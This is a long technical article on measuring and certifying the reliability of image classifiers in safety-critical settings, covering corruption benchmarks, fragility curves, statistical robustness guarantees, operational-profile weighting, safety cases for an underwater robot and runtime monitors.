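Used alone, the proxy needs 51 runs because the label still comes from a vote among 50 copies. It wrongly approved 2.3% of the photographs, but this figure appears to count every approved photograph that would have failed the slower certification, even if no attacker could have changed its label. These extra approvals explain how the combined method can approve more photographs than smoothing. At radius 0.5, the share of photographs the proxy approved fell to 29.0%, compared with 54.7% for smoothing.

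The 5% is a share of all photographs, not just the approved ones, so if the proxy approves 56% of all photographs, almost 9% of its approvals could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues add that the error rate can exceed 5% for particular classes, and that the developer has to set the threshold again if the population of photographs changes.

Proxy certificates also rely on the assumption that the attacker can alter photographs but cannot choose which ones arrive. They therefore don't cover an attacker who finds one photograph that the proxy often wrongly approves and keeps submitting it. This makes them better suited to the tasks that Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the certificate that needs more computation, than to guarding a system against someone who can choose the input.

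## Blurred, rotated and rain-streaked images: choosing the variation to test

Cameras on cars shake on rough roads, lose focus and collect raindrops. The resulting changes to the image are not chosen to cause errors, but they are much larger than the changes that certificates cover, since rotating a photograph by a few degrees alters most of its pixel values. A tester has to decide which conditions to imitate, how severe to make them and how much weight to give each in the result.

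### The average in ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test set of this kind. It contains ImageNet photographs altered in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects such as pixelation. Each corruption has five levels of severity, giving 75 versions of the test set. Developers should not train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model performs under conditions missing from its training data.

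Some corruptions hide the object more than others do, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the score for that corruption is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}} ,$$

and the final score, the mean corruption error, is the plain average over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so its errors were on average about three-quarters of AlexNet's. Most of that gain came from being more accurate to begin with. The extra errors that corruption caused had hardly changed since AlexNet.

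A score of 76.7% is not a failure rate, partly because it is a ratio to another model's errors, but mainly because it weights all corruptions and severities equally, however often each occurs. Frosted-glass blur counts as much as a change in brightness, and the most severe fog counts as much as the mildest. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness with weights that approximate real-world frequencies, but their benchmark omits those weights.

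The weight given to each corruption can change which model looks better. ResNet-18 has a better overall score than VGG-19, an older network (84.7% against 88.9%, where lower is better). But VGG-19 makes fewer errors on unaltered photographs, in fog and under changes of brightness. It does worse on the other 13 corruptions, especially pixelation, where it scores 102% against ResNet-18's 80%. VGG-19 would probably be the better choice for a roadside camera whose main problems are fog and changing brightness.

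### Fragility curves

Structural engineers have a standard way to bring in the missing frequencies. A fragility curve gives the probability that a structure fails at each level of load. According to *Reference prior for Bayesian estimation of seismic fragility curves* (2023), engineers introduced these curves in the 1980s to study earthquake risk at nuclear facilities, with the load expressed as a single number such as the peak acceleration of the ground. A common form has two parameters:

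$$F(a) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln (a/\alpha)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $a$ is the load, $\alpha$ is the load at which half of such structures fail, and $\beta$ sets how gradually the risk rises. Engineers can fit these two parameters to a few observations that record only whether a structure failed. ERDC, the US Army engineers' research centre, found that most published curves are calculated, while others are based on observed failures, expert judgement or a mixture. Testing a classifier is easier, because a program can produce thousands of images at each severity and the tester can simply count the errors.

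The curve alone does not give a failure rate. Engineers combine it with the probability of each load and, as PNNL (2023), a US national laboratory, describes for power and water equipment, with the cost of the damage. If $h_i$ is the share of use that takes place under load $a_i$, the overall failure probability is

$$\lambda = \sum_i h_i\, F(a_i) .$$

This is the integral over the operational profile, with the inputs sorted by load. Suppose a classifier works in clear weather 90% of the time, in light rain 9% and in heavy rain 1%. The last column shows what happens if heavy rain rises to 3% and clear weather falls to 88%:

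| Condition | Failure probability | Contribution, heavy rain 1% | Contribution, heavy rain 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Light rain | 1% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Heavy rain | 20% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| Overall | | 0.38% | 0.78% |

The unweighted mean of the three failure probabilities is 7%, about eighteen times the actual failure rate, and it stays at 7% in a wetter climate where the actual rate doubles. A developer can also use the weighted sum to decide what to improve. At the original frequencies, halving the errors in heavy rain would prevent slightly more failures than eliminating every error in clear weather.

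Testing each condition separately is also efficient. Of 3,000 images drawn from the operational profile, only about 30 would show heavy rain, too few to estimate a 20% failure probability precisely. The tester can instead use 1,000 images of each condition and apply the weights afterwards.

The method assumes that one number describes the load. *Robust a posteriori estimation of probit-lognormal seismic fragility curves* (2025) calls this the sufficiency assumption, meaning that a structure has the same curve whatever kind of earthquake produced the shaking. For a camera, it would mean that 20 millimetres of rain an hour does the same harm by day as at night, which is hard to believe. The severity levels in ImageNet-C are also settings in an image-processing program, so a tester would have to work out what visibility in metres each fog level represents before using the results in the formula.

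### Guarantees for random rotations and blurs

A tester still needs the failure probability within each condition. For changes with a few adjustable settings, such as an angle of rotation or a width of blur, the tester can draw the settings at random and obtain a statistical guarantee for each photograph. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022) do this in *PRoA*. The user chooses a tolerance $\tau$, usually 5%, and the method tests whether the share of altered copies that would fail is at most $\tau$.

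The method keeps drawing copies until the answer is clear. After $n$ copies, let $\hat{\mu}$ be the share that passed. The margin of error at confidence level $1-\delta$ is

$$\varepsilon(n) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \tfrac{1}{1.8}\ln(24/\delta)}{n}} .$$

PRoA certifies the photograph once $\hat{\mu} - \varepsilon \ge 1-\tau$ and rejects it once $\hat{\mu} + \varepsilon < 1-\tau$. An ordinary margin of error would be invalid because it assumes that the tester fixed $n$ beforehand. If the tester instead checks after every copy and stops at the first good result, each check is another chance to reach a wrong conclusion. The formula gives a wider margin that holds at every $n$ simultaneously.

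This flexibility requires more copies. With $\delta = 10^{-4}$, PRoA certifies a photograph only after about 3,800 copies without a failure, while a tester who had fixed the number in advance would need 180. The difference is so large mainly because PRoA uses the same margin whether 1% or 50% of the copies fail, although small shares vary much less from sample to sample. PRoA needs fewer copies to reject a photograph whose copies often fail. In tests of one network on ImageNet with $\delta = 10^{-10}$, it needed an average of 5,820 copies per photograph for rotation but 2,420 for blur, where it rejected most photographs.

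PRoA also counts some copies as failures even though their label hasn't changed. A copy passes only if every class probability changes by less than $d$, half the lead of the top class over the runner-up. This guarantees that the label stays the same, but larger changes in probability don't always change the label.

An ordinary ResNet-18 correctly labelled 76.8% of CIFAR-10 images under random rotations of up to 35 degrees either way, but PRoA certified only 32.0% of the images. By PRoA's strict count, most images therefore failed at more than one angle in twenty, despite the tolerable average. With strong blur, the two figures were 18.1% and 3.4%. Adversarial training raised the certified share under blur to 18.8% but cut it under rotation to 15.4%. A developer therefore can't infer robustness to one natural change from robustness to another, or from robustness to small attacks.

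Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, aim for much lower failure probabilities with a similar number of copies. They record how far the scores moved, as well as whether the label changed. If $Z$ is the largest change in any class probability, then for every positive $t$

$$P(\text{label changes}) \;\le\; P(Z \ge d) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]}{e^{td}} .$$

The method estimates the average on the right from 200 altered copies and picks the $t$ that gives the lowest bound. It repeats this 30 times, keeps the largest of the 30 bounds and divides it by 0.9 for safety. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model labelled 73.4% of images correctly at all 20 angles on a grid. CC-Cert certified 71.0% at a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ and 64.6% at $10^{-10}$. Under blur, 11.0% of images met the $10^{-4}$ limit. Training on blurred images raised this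 to 57.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91% to 81%.

By the 3/n rule, 6,000 copies without a failure support a bound of about 0.05%, so a bound of $10^{-10}$ must rest on an assumption. Pautov and colleagues assume that the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ is about as large as its average. Suppose that one copy in a million fails while the scores of the others barely move. The 6,000 copies would almost certainly miss the failure, and the method could give a bound of $10^{-10}$ when the true failure probability is $10^{-6}$. The guarantee would not apply, because the standard deviation would be about a thousand times the average, but we could not tell this from the sample. The risk seems modest when only the angle varies, because the scores change gradually as the picture turns and a failing angle usually has near-failures around it. The risk is greater when many settings vary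 together.

The most striking result in CC-Cert also came from a combination of changes. The ordinary model classified 91.6% of images correctly at every setting on the grid when the contrast changed by up to 40%, and 58.4% when the brightness changed by up to 40%. When both changed together, it classified no image correctly at every setting on the grid.

### Searching for an unfavourable distribution

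Both guarantees depend on a distribution that the tester chose. If a camera on a firm mount almost always tilts by less than two degrees, a test that makes every angle up to 35 degrees equally likely doesn't estimate that camera's failure probability. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that all earlier work on probabilistic robustness assumes the perturbation distribution is known (*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, ICML 2026). Testers are supposed to justify the distribution they choose for each application, but often can't.

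They propose to report the lowest probabilistic robustness over a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions:

$$\inf_{\omega \in \mathcal{P}} \; P_{\varepsilon \sim \omega}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = y\big).$$

In the weather example, a developer who knows only that heavy rain accounts for between 1% and 3% of use, with clear weather making up the difference, can report the higher failure probability, 0.78%. The result depends on how large the set of distributions is. If the set contained every distribution, one of them would always produce the most damaging change, and the measure would be the same as worst-case robustness.

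Wang and colleagues generate noise from mixtures of a few bell curves. In the main experiment, a small neural network sets the position, width and weight of seven curves from features of the photograph and its correct label. The program draws coarse noise from this mixture, enlarges it to the size of the image and limits every pixel change to 16/255, about 6% of the pixel range. It trains the small network to produce noise that narrows the correct label's lead over other labels, then measures the classifier's failures on test images.

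For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 97.2% of correctly classified images stayed correct under uniform noise and 95.3% under Gaussian noise, but 76.3% did under the noise learned through the search. The failure probability was thus more than eight times as high under the learned noise as under uniform noise. A strong attack within the same limit succeeded on every image. The choice of noise also changed which network did better, with ResNet-18 ahead of ResNet-50 under uniform noise (97.2% to 94.9%) but behind it under the learned noise (76.3% to 86.8%).

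These figures are less conservative than they look, because the search doesn't reliably find the minimum. Noise that may depend on the photograph includes noise that doesn't, so the worst case should be at least as damaging. Yet the classifier kept 84.2% of its correct labels when the noise could depend on the photograph, compared with 73.3% when it couldn't. Noise that depended only on the correct label brought ResNet-18 down to 64.9%, well below the headline figure. When the search against ResNet-50 used features from ResNet-18, ResNet-50's score fell from 86.8% to 80.1%, removing more than half of its apparent lead.

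A developer must still assume a limit on the size of the changes and a family of distributions. Rain streaks and rotations change some pixels by more than the 6% limit used in the experiments, so the results don't cover them. It's also doubtful that noise tuned to a classifier's weaknesses and to the correct label resembles anything a sensor produces. The measure seems most useful as a warning. If the answer falls from 97% to 76% when the distribution changes, a developer needs evidence about the actual noise before relying on the 97%.

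### Modelling the conditions of use

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) takes the opposite approach and tries to write the distribution down. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Wiesbrock divides it into classes, such as season, time of day, rainfall and type of railway line, and gives every combination a probability.

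There are too many combinations to fill in a table by hand, so the modeller enters only how often each condition occurs on its own, which weather records can often supply, and adds simple rules about how conditions depend on one another. For example, it doesn't snow when it is warm, and the temperature follows a curve over the day. An algorithm then computes a joint distribution that matches the entered frequencies exactly and follows the rules as closely as possible. A noise setting loosens rules that hold only roughly.

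These rules can greatly affect the failure probability. If heavy rain occurs 3% of the time and darkness 30%, they could occur together between 0% and 3% of the time, or 0.9% if they are independent. If the classifier fails on half of the images taken in both heavy rain and darkness, this combination contributes between 0 and 1.5 percentage points to the failure probability.

The tester draws random cases from the finished model, turns them into images, usually with a simulator, and runs the system. Wiesbrock also specifies when the testing may stop. Let $p_0$ be the highest acceptable failure probability and $p$ the one that the developer expects, for example half of $p_0$. The number of tests should be at least

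$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sqrt{v} + z_{1-\beta}\,\sqrt{v_0}}{p_0-p}\right)^{2} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of failing a system that is as good as expected and $\beta$ the risk of passing one that only just reaches $p_0$. Each $z$ is the point on a standard bell curve below which the stated share lies, and $v = p(1-p)$ and $v_0 = p_0(1-p_0)$ are the variances of a single pass-or-fail result. With both risks at 5% and $p_0 = 0.1\%$, the tester needs about 31,500 cases. That is ten times the 3,000 clean tests of the 3/n rule, but a system with a failure probability of 0.05% would get through 3,000 tests without an error only about 22% of the time. For a detector that may miss one person on the tracks in a million, the formula gives about 32 million cases with a person in them.

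An overall failure rate can also hide a group that the system serves badly. In Wiesbrock's example, a detector misses people with light skin once in $10^{10}$ cases and people with dark skin twice in $10^8$. If both groups are equally common, the average meets a requirement of $10^{-8}$. Applying the requirement to each group separately, using that group's distribution of the other conditions, avoids this problem, but each group then needs its own full set of tests.

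The model's frequencies and rules have to be correct, and the simulated images have to cause the same errors as real ones. Wiesbrock also asks modellers to refine the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on every case within a class, but concedes that this is hardly achievable in practice. A research project has built a rudimentary railway model and used it to produce test cases for an object detector, but the method has yet to be thoroughly compared with conventional testing. Until then, the main benefit may be that customer and tester can see and dispute each other's assumptions about the weather. Developers who have records from actual use can also estimate the operational profile from those.

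### Predicting combined conditions from simpler tests

Even with a good model of the conditions, there may be too many combinations to test. Three conditions with six severity levels each, counting "absent" as a level, make 216 combinations, and four make 1,296. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) tests only the combinations in which at most two conditions are present and predicts the results for the rest. With three conditions, 91 combinations are tested and 125 are predicted.

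A tester can't reliably estimate accuracy under combined conditions by multiplying the accuracies measured under each one. Multiplying 90%, 80% and 70% gives 50.4%, but this assumes that the conditions act independently, and they often interact, as contrast and brightness did in CC-Cert. Multiplying also counts the errors on unaltered images once for each condition, so a model with 82% accuracy would seem to fall to 55% under three changes that have no effect.

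TestifAI instead trains a random forest of 100 decision trees on the outcomes of the simpler tests to estimate, from the severity levels, the chance that the model answers correctly. Arif and colleagues checked the predictions by running every combination on five tasks, including traffic signs, objects in street scenes and pairs of questions. More than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, and the method needed about 60% to 80% fewer model runs. The error reached 10.9 points in the region where all three conditions were severe.

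That region is difficult because a random forest averages outcomes it has already seen, so it can't predict that three conditions together will be worse than the worst pair it was trained on. The method has to assume that testing pairs reveals most of what happens in larger combinations. Arif and colleagues found that a modest number of three-way tests improves the predictions, and recommend running some when a developer suspects stronger interactions. They also rely on the user to choose realistic conditions. Some of their combined changes made pictures unrecognisable, and an automatic measure of image quality could not always separate those from usable ones.

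An error of 10 percentage points would be unacceptable for clear weather but may be harmless for a rare combination of conditions. If heavy rain, darkness and motion blur coincide in 0.1% of use, that error changes the overall failure probability by only 0.01 percentage points. Like ImageNet-C, TestifAI reports an unweighted average over the combinations the user selects, so a developer who wants a failure rate has to supply each combination's share of use.

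## From local tests to a whole classifier's failure rate

A tester can apply the weighted sum from the weather example to much smaller pieces of the input space. Zhao and colleagues use pieces they call cells, which are so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. A person then needs to label only one example per cell, and a computer can generate as many test inputs around it as the tester wants. The weighted sum combines these local measurements, which are like the noise tests on single photographs, into an estimate of the whole classifier's failure rate.

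### Points on a square

Their worked example comes from a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. Every input is a point on a square with sides of length 1, and it belongs to one of two classes, which you can think of as red and green traffic lights. The task is to train a network on a set of labelled points and then state an upper bound on the probability that it mislabels the next one. Zhao and colleagues do this in four steps:

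1. Measure the smallest distance between two known points with different labels, which is 0.004013, and cut the square into cells with slightly shorter sides of 0.004. This gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells, none of which contains known points of both classes.
2. Estimate each cell's share of use, $Op_i$, from how densely the known points lie around it.
3. Draw random points inside each cell, run the network on them and record the share that it mislabels, $\lambda_i$.
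4. Multiply each cell's share of use by its share of errors, and add up the results:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{62{,}500} Op_i\,\lambda_i .$$

The second step uses kernel density estimation, a standard way of turning scattered points into a smooth distribution. It places a small hill on each of the $n$ known points $X_j$ and adds the hills together:

$$\widehat{Op}(x) = \frac{1}{n h^2} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right).$$

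Here $K$ is a bell-shaped curve and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. A very small bandwidth leaves a spike at every known point, and a very large one blurs real differences between regions. Zhao and colleagues tuned $h$ to 0.2. A cell's share of use is the density at its centre times its area, 0.000016.

This estimate of the operational profile doesn't need labels, which helps because a camera in service can record far more images than anyone could label. If the pattern of use changes, the tester can recompute the shares and keep the error counts.

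The third step does need labels. If a cell contains known points, the tester treats their label as correct for the whole cell. If it contains none, the tester runs the network on random points from the cell and uses the label the network gives most often. If later data show that a cell contains both classes, the method assumes the network always fails there. At 0.04 seconds per cell, testing the whole square takes about 42 minutes.

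### Three error rates for one network

Zhao and colleagues also tried the method on two artificial datasets, one with sparse training points and one with dense ones:

| Data | Test error | Average cell error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 |
| Sparse points | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 |
| Dense points | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 |

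The average cell error counts all cells equally, while the estimated failure probability weights each cell by how often inputs fall in it during use. In the Siemens example, weighting raises the figure by 64% because the network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes. This boundary runs through the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common. In the sparse dataset, the inputs are spread almost evenly, so weighting makes little difference.

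The gap between these figures and the test error is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues take the low average cell error as a sign that the network is robust, and they trust their estimate more than the test error because it rests on more tests. But they also assume that the data come from the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test error is an unbiased estimate of $\lambda$, and the two figures should differ only by chance, but for the sparse dataset they differ by almost a factor of ten. Even with only 100 test points, eight errors would be extremely unlikely if the failure probability were 0.8%.

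### Labels that come from the network itself

The vote in empty cells probably explains much of the gap. Suppose the true boundary between red and green is a vertical line at 0.50, but the network puts it at about 0.52. The network then mislabels a strip about five cells wide, which contains about 2% of points if all points are equally likely. In an empty cell inside the strip, the network gives every point the same wrong label, so the vote makes that label "correct" and the tester counts no errors.

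The tester detects errors only in the empty cells that the network's own boundary cuts through. There are about 250 of these, and at most half of the points in each can be on the losing side of the vote. If all the cells near the boundary are empty, the method therefore reports a failure probability of at most 0.2%, a tenth of the true figure. Smaller cells would lower this estimate further without making the network more accurate. The three error rates are closest for the dense dataset, which fits this explanation.

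Software testers call the underlying difficulty the oracle problem, where an oracle is any source of the right answer. Zhao and colleagues assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. They concede that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions, and suggest spending more on human labels there. But the vote hides those regions, so someone would first have to find them.

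Known points solve only part of the problem, because the method infers the gap between the classes from the data, and the smallest distance between two classes can shrink but not grow as more points arrive. For real images, Zhao and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that the margin between classes in common datasets is three to seven times the radius that robustness researchers usually test. They recommend re-estimating the gap as labelled data accumulate and redrawing the cells if it has changed much.

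### An upper bound that is too close to the estimate

For the Siemens example, Zhao and colleagues report a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899 on the failure probability. Their formula for the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda] + 1.96\,\sqrt{\mathbb{V}[\lambda]} ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\lambda]$ is the estimate and $\mathbb{V}[\lambda]$ its variance. The table lists a variance of 0.000004, whose square root is 0.002, so the bound should be about 0.0088. The printed value is instead the estimate plus 1.96 times 0.000004, without the square root. The other two rows show the same pattern. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, a longer account of the method that a journal published in 2023, repeat all three rows unchanged.

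The mistake is almost certainly in the column heading, and the listed numbers are standard deviations. With a bandwidth of 0.2, the estimated density can't exceed about four times the average, so no cell can hold more than 0.0064% of use. Even if the error in every cell's contribution were typically as large as the contribution itself, the variance would be at most $0.000064 \times 0.0049$, or about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, which is less than a tenth of the listed value. The printed bound therefore seems to follow from the formula.

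Nonetheless, the bound is hard to believe. It lies only 0.16% above the estimate, and the test error is more than three times as high. The bound is this tight because the method treats the errors in all the cells as independent, so overestimates in some cells cancel out underestimates in others. But a bandwidth of 0.2 spans 50 cells, so neighbouring cells get their shares of use from nearly the same data points. If the estimated density in the middle of the square is 10% too low, it is too low in thousands of cells at once, and the failure probability comes out about 0.0005 too low, which is more than a hundred times the listed standard deviation.

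Zhao and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify and say they assume it mainly to make the mathematics tractable. If the training data are balanced, they don't match the operational profile. A tester could then estimate the shares from recordings of similar products or from simulations, adjusted by experts, or keep updating them while the system runs. The tester would need a separate detector for sudden changes in use. The bound doesn't include uncertainty about whether the data represent future use or about the labels in empty cells.

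### Photographs have too many cells

Dividing the values of each of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit into ten ranges would produce $10^{784}$ cells. To apply their method to images, Zhao and colleagues first compress each image with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn an image into a few numbers and to reconstruct the image from those numbers. They use eight numbers for the MNIST digits and 16 for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and divide this smaller space into cells.

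They then test only the most used cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. For each cell, they take many images and estimate the failure probability under noise around each one with multilevel splitting. At the reported speeds, this amounts to about 20 hours of computing for the digits and 43 hours for the photographs. They leave out the variances for these datasets, so the estimates come without upper bounds:

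| Dataset | Test error | Average cell error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough cells to cover, for example, 99% of use and assuming that the classifier always fails in the untested cells. This assumption is safe, but it adds 0.01 to the estimated failure probability. To support a claim that the failure probability is $10^{-4}$, the tested cells would have to cover more than 99.99% of use.

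On images, the average cell error is higher than the test error, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a lack of robustness. The cell error also depends on the choice of noise. They limit its strength according to the distance between classes, so that the labels stay correct, and assume that every noise pattern within the limit is equally likely. In the journal version, the limit is 30% of the pixel range for digits and 10% for photographs. A camera that randomly changed every pixel value by up to 25 brightness steps, as the limit for photographs allows, would be unusually bad. The 23.44% therefore mostly reflects errors on noisy photographs, and users with a better camera could see far fewer failures.

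### Counting common images twice

Dong and colleagues replace the ranking of cells with a random sample. They place a ball of noise around each image in the dataset, choose $k$ of these balls at random and calculate

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i} ,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the failure probability in ball $i$ and the weight $w_i$ is the estimated density of use there. For networks with practically the same test errors as in 2021, the new estimates are 0.047% for MNIST and 31.5% for CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure has fallen by a factor of 77, and it is now far below the network's test error of 2.35%.

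The weights may be partly responsible. If the images come from the operational profile, as the method assumes, common kinds of image already appear more often in the random sample. Weighting them by density counts their frequency a second time. Suppose 90% of use falls in one region and 10% in another of equal size, and the classifier fails on 0.1% of images in the first and 5% in the second. The true failure probability is 0.59%, but the formula gives 0.16%.

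Equal weights would give the right answer in this example. Dong and colleagues calculated the equally weighted average only for comparison, and for both ordinary networks it was higher than the test error. They also checked their method on a decision tree that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The result agreed with an estimate from 100,000 plain random samples, but the model has only 11 inputs, so this is little evidence of how well the method works for images.

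The estimates for single images vary by many orders of magnitude. For one digit, the failure probability under noise was about $6 \times 10^{-19}$. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, it was 42% with the ordinary network and about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ with an adversarially trained one. Whether a particular photograph has a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-22}$ has a negligible effect on an average of 31.5%. Nearly all of that average comes from photographs with high failure probabilities, and a few hundred noisy copies of each photograph are enough to identify them. A tester with limited computing time would therefore do better to test more images less precisely.

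This also limits how low an estimate for the whole classifier can go. Suppose a tester samples 70,000 images from the operational profile and finds a negligible failure probability around every one. By the 3/n rule, up to about 0.004% of use could still consist of images on which the classifier always fails. Splitting avoids having to test an impossibly large number of noisy copies of each image, but it doesn't reduce the number of images the tester has to sample.

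### From a safety target to a requirement on the classifier

Even a correct failure probability doesn't show whether a classifier is good enough. Dong and colleagues address this problem for a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables. The robot follows a planned route, recognises six kinds of object with the YOLOv3 network, keeps a safe distance from them and then enters a docking cage.

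They organise their reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. Regulators in some industries, including the UK nuclear industry, require one. Their main claim is that the robot is acceptably safe, and they divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

They use a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, to find out which failures matter. A team of experts goes through every connection in the system with a list of guide words, such as "no value", "wrong value" and "too late", and works out the possible causes and consequences of each deviation. For instance, a misclassification can make the object detector output a wrong value. The robot may then navigate erratically, come too close to an asset or hit it. Possible remedies include acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability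 for the classifier on critical objects, and keeping a larger distance when the detector is uncertain.

The next step is a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to failures of components. An OR gate means that any one of several events is enough to cause the next event, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen together. For independent events with small probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$,

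$$P_{\text{OR}} \approx p_1 + p_2 + \dots , \qquad P_{\text{AND}} = p_1\,p_2 \cdots$$

Engineers can calculate a system's risk from the risks of its components, or start from a tolerable risk for the system and divide it among the components.

In an example with invented numbers, the robot may lose its safe distance on at most one mission in 10,000, and the engineers allot half of this risk to misclassifications. A sonar alarm fails to warn of a nearby object 1% of the time, and the robot gets too close only if the classifier and the alarm both fail. The classifier can therefore be allowed a dangerous error on at most 0.5% of missions. If the robot meets 50 objects per mission, this is about $10^{-4}$ per object, and by the 3/n rule the engineers need 30,000 independent encounters without a failure.

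The result depends heavily on the AND gate. If clutter on the seabed confuses both the camera and the sonar, the alarm might fail in 20% of the cases in which the classifier fails. The requirement then becomes 20 times stricter, at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ per object, and the test needs 600,000 encounters. Common-cause failures like this also made several versions of flight software less reliable together than engineers had hoped.

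### What the underwater robot showed

Dong and colleagues did not do such a calculation for their robot because they had no numerical safety target. They suggest human divers and operators of remotely controlled vehicles as a benchmark, but data on their performance are scarce. French railway law similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. UK law instead requires reducing a risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Neither principle gives a numerical target until someone has measured the existing risk or the cost of reducing it.

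They estimated the failure probability of the robot's classifier after compressing each 256-by-256-pixel image to eight numbers. Adversarial training lowered the estimate, but it also lowered the detector's average precision, a standard score between 0 and 1, from 0.917 to 0.854 on test images. The score for the docking cage fell from 0.911 to 0.715. A robot that has to find its cage at the end of every mission might therefore fail more often, even though its estimated failure probability is lower.

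The trade-off was worse on a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training cut the average precision from 0.988 to 0.801, and for one-way signs from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can harm reliability when it lowers ordinary accuracy too much.

Their argument for the underwater robot covers only whether the classifier labels an object correctly, not whether the detector finds the object in time, locates it correctly and keeps track of it. They count only the frame in which an object first appears, which sensibly avoids treating hundreds of nearly identical frames as separate tests. Mistakes in later frames would then fall under the claim about tracking, which still has no supporting evidence.

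The study is therefore useful mainly as an example of the method. It shows how an engineer can derive a limit on misclassifications from the requirement that the robot must not hit a pipeline, and which measurements are missing.

### The objection to resting safety on the model

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) approach AI from the engineering of critical systems such as flight control. Their first key question is "What is the system?" Zhao cites them when cautioning that safety depends on the whole system, not on the model alone. In an October 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby object that attention is shifting from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they consider the opposite of what is needed.

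They also raise a more basic doubt in another report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), which argues that testing alone is insufficient where very high confidence is required, so engineers must thoroughly understand how critical components work inside. In the first version of the report, they judged a nearly complete understanding of this kind infeasible for machine learning. If they are right, a better estimate of the classifier's failure probability can't justify relying on the classifier alone in a critical role.

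According to Zhao, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defence in depth, or several layers of protection, so that no single failure causes an accident. In the underwater robot example, which uses invented figures, adding an alarm that works 99% of the time lets the classifier fail 100 times as often, provided that the two fail independently. Without the alarm, showing that the classifier meets the stricter requirement would take 100 times as many tests.

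Even with several layers, a fault tree needs a failure probability for the classifier, and some errors are hard to guard against. Sonar can measure the distance to an object without any learned component, but it may not be able to tell a pipeline from a power cable. When only the network can recognise the object, a separate layer can limit the damage from a mistake but can't correct the mistake.

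### Which guarantees are achievable

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) compare three kinds of guarantee in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. A deterministic guarantee rules out failures. A probabilistic guarantee states the probability that no failure occurs. A statistical guarantee uses data to put an upper bound on the error probability with a stated confidence, much like the generalisation bounds in aviation.

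They consider deterministic guarantees infeasible in practice, because nobody can foresee everything a system will meet in an open environment such as a city street. They know of no practical way to obtain tight probabilistic guarantees, which leaves statistical guarantees. They say one efficient family of verification methods can handle networks with up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in real systems have millions.

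Assessors of conventional safety software sometimes argue that a program is possibly perfect, meaning that it may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues think this is unlikely for any learned model in a real application, because failures are so easy to find. Some of the error may also come from inconsistent labels. If two people label the same image differently, there is no single right answer for a classifier to learn.

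They therefore propose to guarantee the network together with a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks each input and warns when the network might be wrong. The monitor groups similar cases from records of the network's past decisions and draws a box around each group, positive for correct decisions and negative for wrong ones. It accepts a new decision that falls in a positive box and rejects one that falls in a negative box.

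This requires one guarantee about how often the network is wrong within each box, and another about how often future inputs fall inside the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two to future work. A simple version is possible if the monitor warns about every input outside the positive boxes. Then, if the error probability is at most 0.1% in every positive box, the chance that the monitor accepts a wrong decision is at most 0.1% overall.

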